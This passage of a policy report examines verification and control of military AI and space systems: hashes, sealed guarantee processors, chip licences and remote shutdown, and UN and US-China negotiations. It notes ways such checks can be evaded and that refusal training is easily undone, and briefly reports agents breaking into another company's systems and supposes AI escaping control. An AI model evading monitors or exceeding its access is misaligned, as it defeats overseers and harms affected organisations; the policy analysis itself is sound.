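The order matters because a state that has handed over its commitments cannot substitute innocent records afterwards. Some leading AI chips already have security features, known as confidential computing, that could produce the commitments. New devices on the network cables could also produce them, and using both would protect against a flaw in either. The network devices might take only months to build, but adding new functions to the chips would take years. Nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

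With a complete record of how a developer trained a model, a checker could repeat parts of the training and compare the results. For everyday use of a model, checking a random sample would be cheaper. If a share f of all uses break the rule and the checker tests n of them, the chance of catching at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of uses break the rule, testing 300 gives a 95% chance of finding a violation, assuming the test always recognises one. If only one use in a million breaks the rule, the chance is about 0.03%. Sampling can therefore reveal routine cheating but would almost certainly miss a single attack.

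Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work. Both depend on governments wanting verification.

Harack and colleagues discuss a 2013 proposal by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann for weapons to keep records too. Each weapon would log its sensor readings and orders and release only the commitments. If someone later alleged an unlawful strike, the owner could open the log for that engagement, perhaps after the war. Any later change to the log would be detectable because it would no longer match the commitment. But the log cannot show that the weapon recorded the truth, and any people who analysed it would learn about the owner's tactics. A log also cannot stop an unlawful strike, although commanders might be more careful if they knew they might have to open it.

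### Detecting a change after inspection

A common way to detect altered software is to compare hashes, which are short strings that a mathematical function calculates from files. In Mittelsteadt's example, the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis in the King James Version become a 64-character hash, and changing one word would produce a completely different hash. An inspector could keep the hash of a weapon's software without keeping the code, then compare it with a new hash on the next visit. A device inside the weapon might also calculate the hash regularly and broadcast it.

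A matching hash shows only that the code has not changed since it was inspected, so it is no more reliable than the original inspection. The inspector also has to trust whatever calculates the hash, because a dishonest owner could hash a copy of the approved program while running a different one. Mittelsteadt thought it very unlikely that anyone would break the best hash functions, but still advised governments to prepare for it.

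Legitimate updates are a bigger practical problem. Each remote update to SkyFall's interceptors, for example, would produce a new hash and require a new inspection. Harack and colleagues mention speculative hardware that would bind one model to one device permanently. That would remove the need for repeat inspections, but it would also prevent the owner from fixing errors.

Electronics also give off faint radiation as they run. Mittelsteadt proposes a sensor that would learn a weapon's normal radiation pattern and alert inspectors when it changed, without reading any code. In research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a similar method detected malware more than 99% of the time. Spotting malware in a familiar system is easier than monitoring an AI on a battlefield, where ageing circuits, nearby power lines and jammers can alter the signal. Mittelsteadt doesn't give a false-alarm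 rate, which inspectors would need to know whether they could act on an alert.

Periodic inspections could give enough warning of a missile force that takes years to build, but not of a satellite that is already close to its target and needs only new instructions.

### A sealed processor that enforces an agreed rule

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would check compliance continuously. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a tamper-proof enclosure holds an AI chip, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can encrypt it and sign statements about it. The chip's owner could prove, for example, that training a model took less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the exact figure.

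If someone tries to open the enclosure, a circuit erases the secret keys the device needs to sign its statements. The circuit could also ruin the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The designers keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

In its mildest form, the device only verifies claims that the owner chooses to prove. It could also enforce rules. Suppose several states agree that no training run may pass a certain size until the model has taken a safety test. The processors in a data centre would add up their computation, pause the run at the limit and resume it only after receiving a valid test result. The owner alone or a group of states could have the power to change the rule. To keep devices up to date, the processor could block any chip that had not installed an update for, say, three months.

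Rival blocs would have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the blocs design it together and justify every choice, which would make it harder to hide a flaw. If they cannot cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. Neither bloc could then secretly loosen the rules. But a bloc that hid a trigger in its own processor could force a disagreement and stop the other's chips.

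**Sensitive sites.** A biology laboratory could use flexHEGs to show that it was analysing dangerous data in ordinary ways rather than training a powerful AI model on it. Outsiders would learn nothing else about its research. The laboratory would still need other safeguards to show that nobody had taken the data elsewhere.

**Weapons.** A flexHEG in a drone might confirm that the drone's software required a human decision before a strike. If the device only verified compliance, the owner could stop reporting at any time, so the arrangement would last only while both sides wanted it. A device that enforced the rule would bind the owner more firmly, but the owner could still replace it with an unrestricted chip when war broke out. Aarne and Petrie have no solution to this. They also don't know how to turn arms control commitments into rules a processor can check, or how a state could prove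 it had installed the device properly without exposing the rest of the weapon.

They also consider having chips in civilian drones lock when someone uses the drones for war. But a chip can hardly detect that it is flying a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping parcels or bombs.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their flexHEG design is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules. When they published in April 2025, flexHEGs were a proposal that drew on existing parts, not a working system.

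### When the inspector can switch off the chip

Remote shutdown of chips is the clearest example of a verification tool that can also be used as a weapon. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security proposed AI chips that run only while they hold a valid licence. In outline, the chip would send a licence server its identity and perhaps evidence of its location or use. If these met the rules, the server would return a signed licence for a limited time or amount of computing. When the licence ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until it received another. Petrie and colleagues describe a narrower version, in which a chip needs a licence only for certain computations, such as very large ones.

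Whoever ran the licence server could shut down a system by refusing to renew its licence, without sending an "off" command. This would work even against smugglers, whom inspectors might never find. But the operator could also refuse to renew the licences of a rival country's hospitals or armed forces. A hacker who stole the signing key could issue licences to smugglers, and one who blocked the server could shut down honest users' systems.

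Shorter licences stop stolen chips sooner, but they also mean that a server failure stops more chips. If chips renew on the last day of a 30-day licence, and these dates are evenly spread, a stolen chip could run for up to 30 days and a three-day server failure would stop 10% of chips. With three-day licences, a stolen chip would stop within three days, but the same failure would stop every chip. Renewing early would reduce the number of chips stopped by a failure, but a chip with time left on its licence would take longer to stop if stolen.

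Sharing control of the server would change who could abuse it. Harack and colleagues warn that if any one state could cut off chips in an emergency, it might do so to gain an advantage in war or industry. The group might almost never order a shutdown if a few states could veto it. Aarne and Petrie reject having one bloc build the guarantee processors for another, because the builder could hide a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict the other bloc's chips.

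Nvidia and China both object to this kind of control. Nvidia says it worries that hackers could exploit kill switches, while Chinese regulators worry about the US government. A licence system would expose chips to both dangers. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in selling chips that foreign buyers trust, but that doesn't make its security argument wrong.

Both objections are weaker against a location check, which cannot disable a chip. They still apply, because an army that considers its chips vital would not want a rival to know where they are.

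### Where American chip rules stand

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, concerns the location of chips. A House of Representatives committee approved it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports that the act and two related bills are now due to join the annual defence package. Congress has passed such a package every year for half a century.

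The table also draws on The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* and on Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) ("Nvidia privately told a congressman that it can track its chips").

| Bill | Main effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Location or inventory checks on advanced AI chips sent abroad; makers must report suspected diversion | Awaiting a vote on the defence package |
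| AI Overwatch Act | No sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Awaiting the same vote |
| Match Act | Pressure on allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China | Awaiting the same vote |
| Remote Access Security Act | Federal power to regulate the renting of chips over the internet | Proposed |
| Representative Bill Foster's licensing bill | Each advanced chip must check its licence before connecting | Planned for 2027 |

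According to Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, companies could comply with the Chip Security Act through site inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips. Signals are the hardest to evade, and CSET concluded in September that they are also the cheapest. In March, the chip industry's trade association, which includes Nvidia, had called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

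Nvidia's recent conduct supports Foster's account. On 30 November it said that some AI cloud providers outside the United States would have to use its location software, which already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. This commercial use shows that location checks can work at scale. But most of the customers using them have no reason to deceive Nvidia, so it doesn't show that the checks would catch a smuggler who kept a chip offline or faked its signals.

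Foster's planned bill would go beyond locating chips to controlling whether they run. If it passed, Chinese buyers who suspect that American chips contain an off switch would be right.

### A worked example: an inspection satellite with no attack mode

Suppose country A builds a satellite whose AI steers it around other satellites to photograph them. Country B wants proof that the software has no attack mode. Searching the code for one would achieve little, because the program that brings the satellite within 200 metres of a target could steer it into the target if someone changed a single number.

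The two countries need a more precise rule. They might agree that the satellite must always be able to stop 200 metres short of any spacecraft whose owner has not consented to a closer visit. If its thrusters can slow it by a metres per second every second, and it is d metres from that boundary, its closing speed v must satisfy

v ≤ √(2ad)

If a is 0.1, the limit is 4 metres per second when the satellite is 80 metres from the boundary and 2 metres per second at 20 metres. A real rule would also have to allow for orbital motion. It would need separate limits on radio power and lasers, since a satellite can jam or blind another from well outside 200 metres.

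Before launch, A could put a checkpoint like Mittelsteadt's between the AI and the thrusters. B's inspectors would read the checkpoint's code without examining the AI itself. The checkpoint would have to be able to brake, because blocking commands would not stop a satellite already on a collision course. It would also need its own distance sensor, because the AI could supply false measurements. Inspectors would also have to confirm that no other computer could send commands to the thrusters, which would show them much of the satellite's design. PAXSAT, Canada's proposed inspection satellite, raised a similar concern about revealing secrets.

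| Method | What it would settle | What it would leave open | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration and radar tracking | That the satellite exists and roughly how it moves | Its software, and whether it kept 200 metres away | In use |
| Inspection of the checkpoint | That the AI cannot order a forbidden approach | Hidden connections and later changes | Design |
| Hash sent from orbit | That the reported code is the approved code | Whether the satellite runs the code it reports | Hashing in use; trusted reports from a rival's satellite are a design |
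| Radiation sensor | That the computer behaves as it did on the ground | False alarms in orbit | Research tests, on malware |
| Tamper-evident log | What the satellite recorded during a disputed approach | Whether its sensors were accurate; any damage already done | Design |
| Sealed processor | That the satellite keeps obeying the rule | Whether A installed a way round it | Design |

Once the satellite is in orbit, B can no longer open it for inspection. But A cannot easily replace the sealed processor, so the chip-swapping problem that worries Aarne and Petrie is smaller for satellites than for drones. Remote updates are the remaining danger. If every update needed B's signature, B could refuse an urgent repair and leave A's satellite useless. As a compromise, A could update the software without B's signature, but the satellite would automatically broadcast a notice of the change so that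 B could move its own spacecraft away.

With all these methods, B could be fairly confident about this one satellite, but would know nothing about the next one and could not stop A from using the photographs to plan an attack by other means.

### Proving that an ability to overpower rivals is absent

A promise never to overpower another country with AI is far broader than the satellite rule, which is narrow enough to write as a formula. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise believable if it alone had AI that outperformed people at most or all cognitive tasks. The promise is meant to make rivals less likely to attack first out of fear, the central danger in the debate over MAIM.

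Rivals would have to believe that no powerful American AI system exists without their knowledge, which could require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. They would also have to believe that every system they do know about either lacks the dangerous abilities or would refuse to use them.

It is hard to guarantee that an AI system lacks the relevant abilities. They may emerge as AI becomes more capable in general, so developers would have to find and suppress them. Even a system with no obvious military skills could help to invent a weapon, which would still work if the system were then deleted. A system that is itself safe might also help to build an unsafe successor.

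A guarantee of refusal has other weaknesses. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and users have often found ways to bypass refusals. Anyone who has a model's files can also cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. The United States would therefore have to prove both that the original model refused and that nobody had altered it since, while keeping its methods secret.

Promises alone would not fill the gap. In Patell and Guest's formal model, an aggressive state that has gained a decisive lead keeps its word only if

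V ≤ m

where V is what it would gain by dominating its rival and m is what it would lose by breaking its promise. A damaged reputation may be a small price for dominance. Spending money in advance to show good intentions doesn't help either, because an aggressive state would gladly pay to avoid being attacked before it was ready.

Some of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas would raise m or remove the option of attacking. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. It could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks, although either side might try to fool their sensors. A weapon that disables itself outside a permitted area would be harder to fool, because it has to detect only where it is, not who started a war. Any such weapons would reassure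 a rival only if they made up a large part of the American arsenal. Patell and Guest also describe a switch that would cut power to important military data centres if the United States struck first, though an enemy might trigger it with false evidence. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept measures like these today.

They are more hopeful about partial reassurance. A rival may doubt that AI can give any country such power, that the United States will get it first, or that the United States would use it to destroy others. If so, modest evidence of restraint might be enough to prevent an attack. That is a reasonable argument for measures that fall short of proof, but the United States might not find out whether its rivals were convinced until it was too late.

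## Negotiations and proposals: the rules that have been suggested

A method of checking compliance is useful only if governments agree on a rule to check. They have drafted many rules for space and for military AI, but few are binding. Governments indicate which rules they would accept through their votes, speeches and working papers. These are weaker evidence than a signed treaty, because a government can safely support a text it expects a rival to block.

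### A weapons treaty or rules of behaviour

Russia and China want a treaty against weapons in space. In August 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's representative at the UN in Geneva, said that Moscow had proposed a ban on deploying weapons there and on threatening or using force against objects in orbit, according to TASS's *Russian envoy cautions US, West against triggering arms race in outer space* (2026). Russia also invited states to make legal commitments not to place any weapon in space on 21 October, the day the United States complained to the UN about Kosmos-2612, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti. China says it is committed to negotiating a legal instrument, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Told Certain States Declaring Outer Space ‘a War-Fighting Domain’*.

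The best argument for a treaty is that a country bound only by behaviour rules could keep armed satellites near those of its rivals, announce every manoeuvre, and break the rules only on the day it attacked. Pakistan has argued at the United Nations for rules that cover both capabilities and behaviour, and warned that ignoring capabilities could lead to the weaponisation of space.

Many Western states prefer to start with rules on behaviour because other governments can see it. Canada made this case in July 2026 for banning tests that destroy a satellite with a missile fired from the ground. Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian legal officer, compared such a ban to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, according to *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (2026), an account by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) of an event it ran. Governments had wanted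 to ban all nuclear tests but settled for a narrower ban because of mistrust and problems with verification. Nobody has carried out a destructive missile test against a satellite since 2021, and 38 states have promised not to.

The comparison is reasonable for missile tests, which scatter debris that radars can track. It is less helpful for inspector satellites, because observers can see that one is approaching another satellite but not why. A ban on destructive missile tests would also not cover satellites that can ram or jam others.

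Each side's proposal also suits its own forces. A ban on placing weapons in space would constrain Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system that may include interceptors in orbit, but not Russia's and China's ground-based missiles. Gatilov's ban on force would forbid firing those missiles at satellites, but not owning them. Behaviour rules would let the United States deploy its interceptors as long as it used them responsibly.

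A ban has also become harder to negotiate because it would now require states to remove weapons. After the United States confirmed in September that it had weapons in orbit, China warned against turning space into a "battlefield", according to CBS News' *U.S. confirms for the first time that it has deployed weapons* (2026). Reuters then reported that China had tested a weapon in orbit in late October. President Trump responded that "we test weapons in space" too, according to Eurasia Review's *China Developing Space-Based Weapons That Threaten US National Security, Pentagon Says*. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it had no knowledge of the test.

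Most governments seem to see the two approaches as compatible. In 2021 a United Nations committee approved a resolution on responsible behaviour by 163 votes to 8, and Russia and China were among those against. In December 2025 the General Assembly approved one on transparency and confidence-building, a cause Russia has long sponsored, by 173 votes to 3. The United States, Israel and Ukraine voted against it, according to UN records. Since the UN has 193 members, at least 143 of them voted for both. But the few opponents include the three countries with the most capable military satellites, and no rule would achieve much without them.

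The European Union takes a middle position. It wants norms of behaviour alongside later treaties, and says other states may see an unannounced close approach as a threat, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space*.

### The UN working group

Since 2025 the two camps have shared one UN working group on preventing an arms race in outer space, which replaced the two groups that the General Assembly had planned. It meets in Geneva for two five-day sessions a year until 2028, according to *Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Its recommendations are due in mid-2028.

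The group spent its first session, a week in April 2025, on procedure (Project Ploughshares, 2025). In July it agreed to discuss binding obligations on one track and voluntary measures on another. Samson and West point out in *Space Security in Geneva* (2025) that many subjects appear on both tracks, which duplicates work but keeps both camps in the talks. The American delegation hardly spoke.

States at that session disagreed over whether the group could interpret the Outer Space Treaty. This matters a great deal for inspector satellites because the treaty's duties to show "due regard" and to consult about harmful interference might already require notice of a close approach, if states agreed to read them that way. Russia called such interpretation an unacceptable revision of the law and said it was outside the group's mandate. Britain, Austria and the Netherlands replied that interpreting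 a treaty is a normal part of applying it. If Russia's view prevails, the group would have to write a new rule to require such notice. The Philippines reaffirmed the duty of due regard at the July 2026 session, according to its space agency (PhilSA, 2026).

That session produced a modest sign of convergence. Pakistan, which had abstained in the 2021 vote on responsible behaviour, submitted draft wording for both a treaty and voluntary norms, including wording on uncoordinated close approaches. The draft contains general principles, and Pakistan plans to add technical detail later.

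### Notice, consent and distance

States had already shown interest in rules on approaching foreign satellites. Project Ploughshares' *The Open-Ended Working Group on Reducing Space Threats* noted that members of an earlier UN group increasingly agreed on the need for notice and consultation. In July 2025 Türkiye suggested both for high-risk manoeuvres.

The fullest draft text is by Louis Reitmann, a researcher at the Vienna centre. Reitmann's brief, also called *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (2026), proposes that states publish the timing and trajectory of close approaches in military tests and exercises, and any precautions against interference. Docking with or capturing another satellite would require its owner's or operator's agreement. Operators would publish contact details and answer one another's messages promptly, and states would announce in advance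 when a satellite would release a smaller one.

The duty to give notice covers only tests and exercises, so a state could classify an uninvited inspection of a rival's satellite as an ordinary operation and not report it. The draft would have required notice of Kosmos-2543's release of an object in 2020, if that was a weapon test, but perhaps not of the approach to ICEYE-X36. To close this gap, the rule would have to require notice of every close approach to a foreign satellite, whatever its purpose.

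Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) goes further on consent and suggests that states refrain from approaches that are "non-consensual and uncoordinated". It also recommends sending notices through the UN under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, because the UN would circulate them to every government, whereas a notice on a national website reaches only those who look for it.

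The proposals differ in how much inspection they would permit.

| Proposal | Source | Could a state still photograph a rival's satellite at close range without permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent before docking or capture | Reitmann | Yes |
| Notice of approaches in military tests and exercises | Reitmann | Yes |
| Notice and consultation before high-risk manoeuvres | Türkiye | Yes, after talking to the other side |
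| No approach that lacks both consent and coordination | Secure World Foundation | Only if coordinating without consent is enough |
| No unauthorised rendezvous | Participants in a 2025 workshop | No |

The workshop in the last row brought together companies, researchers and officials from 18 countries. Reitmann (2025), in *Unlocking Progress on PAROS*, reports its ideas, which the participants did not have to endorse. (PAROS is the UN's abbreviation for preventing an arms race in outer space.) A voluntary halt to unauthorised rendezvous would give satellites the most protection from attackers. It would also prevent any state from inspecting a suspected weapon at close range without its owner's consent.

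The workshop also discussed having each state announce the distance at which it considers a foreign object a threat. Such a distance would give the state time to respond. An object flying 2.5 kilometres below its target gains about 24 kilometres on each orbit, so it takes nearly three and a half hours to cover the last 50 kilometres but only 20 minutes to cover the last five. The rule would also need a speed limit, because satellites on crossing orbits often pass within 50 kilometres of each other by coincidence.

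The drawback of declaring a distance is that a rival then knows exactly how close it can come. And if a bodyguard satellite is programmed to respond at that distance, a navigation error could set it off. Participants still thought announced distances would prevent some misunderstandings, even if countries chose different distances. That seems right as long as coming too close triggers a message rather than a weapon.

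Participants also suggested that states announce rendezvous between their own satellites, so that others, including amateur observers, could compare the flight with the plan. Trying the system on these domestic rendezvous first would show, with little effort, whether operators send accurate notices.

### What the Space Norms Atlas measures

Reitmann based his draft on a survey of what states had already proposed. That survey, *The Space Norms Atlas* (Reitmann, 2026), used more than 1,200 data points from UN discussions since 2012 to identify about 150 possible norms. It shows how much support each has received and which ones states have adopted by consensus. Reitmann concludes that norms are emerging whether or not every state agrees to pursue them.

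The atlas is good evidence of what diplomats are willing to say but poor evidence of what armed forces do. According to Reitmann's own workshop report, few if any confidence-building measures have entered national regulations or operations, although many have broad support. A norm that governments praise in Geneva but ignore in orbit might mislead an operator who relied on it. Britain, a leading supporter of the behaviour approach, paid for the atlas, which is a reason to check its conclusions but does not make the underlying record less useful.

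The Vienna centre (VCDNP) uses this work to argue for tackling one threat at a time. Its *A Results Oriented and Form Flexible Approach to PAROS* (2026) suggests that states first adopt measures in national policy, then put the ones that work into a treaty. Nuclear inspections also grew from limited beginnings. This approach would disappoint supporters of a treaty, since weapons would stay legal in the meantime.

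The working group met again in November 2026, the halfway point of its term. No official account of the outcome appears to be public yet. Iran's state broadcaster reports that Iran, China, Russia, Belarus and Cuba issued a joint statement condemning the American weapons in orbit. The five said voluntary measures cannot replace binding law, and called for negotiations on a treaty that many countries could verify. The American announcement seems to have hardened the position of the countries that want a treaty, but the statement comes from one side and does not show how the others responded.

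Governments also disagree about what counts as provocation. RAND's *Managing Duality in Space* (2026), a record of a Washington workshop, distinguishes behaviour in orbit, such as a close approach, from effects on Earth, such as using satellite images to guide a military operation. The United States complains about Kosmos-2612's behaviour, while Russia objects to the effects of commercial satellites that help Ukraine. A rule on approaches would address only the American complaint, so Russia may want something in return.

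### Talks on autonomous weapons

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts drafted "elements for an instrument", according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Campaigners wanted the conference to turn these elements into a treaty within a year.

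Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating an accord on AI "killer robots", but a UN conference only told governments to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", the conference president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The United States and Russia both opposed binding rules.

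The new mandate still goes further than earlier ones because it lets the expert group draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called that a "significant achievement" but admitted that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

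In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But the conference decides by consensus, so one determined opponent was enough to stop negotiations there. The supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, but it would not bind the major military powers that stayed out.

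Ukraine was among the states that supported a binding protocol or were willing to accept one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. It took this position even though its survival depends partly on increasingly autonomous interceptors, which it may expect a protocol to permit.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricting the rest. An interceptor that attacks only drones would fall into the restricted group if its behaviour were predictable enough. The conference president said the coming talks would likewise sort weapons into those that states can prohibit and those they can regulate. Negotiators would then have to decide whether an interceptor belongs in the regulated group if a software update could make it target people.

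### The United States and China

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, after President Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had reached a broader agreement, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding ("SI" is the Trump administration's term for AI).

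Bessent also said that AI should not authorise major military operations by itself. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained what would count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. A rule covering "any" decision could apply to a gun that shoots down drones automatically, while a rule covering "major operations" would not. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe someone who approves each shot or someone who switched the weapon on a week earlier.

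Two researchers had tried to make such promises more precise before the presidents met. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) presents an American perspective by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and a Chinese one by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue that has run since 2019 and helps inform official talks. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes their proposals, which neither government has officially endorsed.

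Sisson would give only humans the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously or deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons. He also wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same phrase for different levels of autonomy. Sisson's rule would reduce accidental attacks but would not protect the target from deliberate ones, since a general could still order an attack on a warning system.

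Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, because automated exchanges in cyberspace could escalate faster than people can intervene. After the presidents' September summit, Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. But a leader who has just lost control of an AI system may prefer to keep quiet rather than use the channel.

Reciprocal warning would address that by requiring governments to call, not just giving them the option. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and of signs of interference with their missile warning systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Extended to AI, these promises would require each government to warn the other if an AI system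 from its territory escaped control and might reach the other's networks. Each would also have to report suspected AI interference with its own warning systems before responding to it.

If an American laboratory's agent broke into a Chinese power company, the Chinese government would see only an intrusion from American servers unless the US government warned it. It would learn from a warning that nobody ordered the attack, which login details the agent was using and how to block it. A government could abuse the arrangement by describing a deliberate attack as an accident, but it would then have to hand over information that helps the victim stop the attack. The US government can also warn only of attacks it knows about. OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so a duty to warn other governments would need to come with a duty on companies to report quickly.

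### Whether any text covers attacks on AI

None of these diplomatic texts gives a system special protection because it uses AI, but some would protect AI systems for other reasons. Under Reitmann's draft, states should not disrupt critical civilian services across borders by interfering with satellites' computers. This rule would cover an attack on the AI that steers a communications satellite. Jiang's list would protect an AI system that runs a hospital network. Outside diplomacy, Mazarr's proposal that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI comes closest to a general rule.

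The proposed rules address attacks on machines only indirectly. The Red Cross proposal treats weapons aimed at objects more leniently than weapons aimed at people, but it does not distinguish autonomous objects from other objects. This is probably sensible, because what people lose when a system fails depends on what it was doing for them, whether or not it used AI.

### Seven kinds of rule compared

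The table compares the main options for AI systems that inspect or disable others. Its ratings of lost work are judgements about inspection, repair and emergency response. Options marked as extensions apply an existing idea to a new kind of system.

| Option | What it restricts | Who checks | Useful work lost | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ban | Owning or deploying certain systems | Inspectors, ideally before launch | A lot, if it covers craft that only resemble weapons | Russia and China, for weapons in space |
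| Notice of approaches | Unannounced close approaches | Anyone with good tracking data | Little: surprise inspections | Türkiye and Reitmann |
| Protected targets | Interference with listed systems | Mainly the victim | Almost none, since observing stays legal | Reitmann for satellites, Jiang for infrastructure |
| Human authorisation | Attacks that no person has ordered | Mainly the owner | Some: defence that needs to be very fast | Sisson and Jiang |
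| Separate monitor | Inspectors that can also disable | Inspectors of the monitor itself | Some: immediate shutdown | Extension of nuclear inspection practice |
| Joint custody | Any one state's sole control of an off switch | All the states that hold keys | Some: quick action in an emergency | Hendrycks and colleagues, as shared off-switches |
| Licensing | Unlicensed operators | The operator's own government | Little, apart from delay | Extension of one country's rule for commercial satellites |

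The problem with a capability ban is that the same spacecraft can be used for repair or as a weapon. Supporters could narrow the ban to equipment with no peaceful use, such as a gun that fires projectiles at satellites. That would allow repair craft, but satellites could still ram one another, and someone would have to look inside each one before launch.

Notice of an inspection lets a satellite's owner prepare by switching off a transmitter or turning a sensor away. But the owner cannot rebuild the satellite in a few hours, so its shape and main equipment would still be visible. Chemical weapons inspectors already work with this compromise, because the inspected state gets some notice of even their most intrusive visits.

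Reitmann's list of protected targets includes satellites for missile warning, nuclear command, treaty verification and military reconnaissance. It would extend the kind of promise the superpowers made about monitoring satellites in 1972 to more systems. The main objection is that many satellites on the list also help armies fight. In 2025, Russia and Iran argued that commercial satellites supporting military operations could be legitimate targets. Negotiators could respond by limiting the list to systems whose loss might lead to nuclear war. Reconnaissance satellites would be the hardest to keep on it, even though they also verify treaties. Secure World Foundation suggests that states use the UN's register of space objects to mark satellites that are critical for civilian and humanitarian services. A state might mark too many, but an attacker could not claim that it didn't know a marked satellite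 was critical.

Governments find human authorisation the easiest rule to endorse, probably because outsiders can hardly check whether it is followed. The rule could also lead to deaths if a person had to approve every shot at an incoming swarm. Sisson limits it to attacks that could start a war, which addresses the danger of delay better than the difficulty of checking. A checkpoint like the one Mittelsteadt designed for drones might let inspectors confirm that a weapon required a human order, if armies were willing to show them that part of the weapon.

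Separating monitoring from the power to disable follows the practice of nuclear inspectors, who report violations but cannot shut a plant down. The drawback is delay, which OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests can be serious. The answer may be to apply the separation only to outside inspectors. A company could let its monitor stop its own agents automatically, while a foreign or public inspector could observe the agents but not disable them. This limit on inspectors would also reduce the harm if someone hacked one.

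Joint custody would split the power to shut a system down among several states, much as some banks require two keys to open a vault. Critics fear that vetoes would make the shutdown power useless, so it matters how many keys are required. Suppose five states hold keys, and each has a 10% chance of supporting an unjustified shutdown and a 10% chance of failing to support a justified one.

| Keys needed | Chance that an unjustified shutdown goes ahead | Chance that a justified shutdown goes ahead |
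|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring three keys looks by far the best, but only because the example assumes that the states decide independently. If three of them were allies who always acted together, the chance of an unjustified shutdown would rise from 0.9% to 10%, and the other two states would have no say. Rivals would therefore probably insist that at least one key come from each side, which would give each side a veto again. That may be tolerable for a switch meant only for dangers that both sides fear.

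Licensing is the most familiar of the seven. Participants at Reitmann's workshop described a country where companies must clear planned close approaches with a government agency, and suggested that the agency pass these plans on to other countries. However, governments rarely require licences of their own armed forces, which fly the satellites that worry other states most. Even so, if every commercial approach had a licence and a published plan, other states could more easily recognise an approach without either as military. For software, a government could license companies whose AI agents test or defend other people's networks, and require each agent to carry an identifier that it could not remove.
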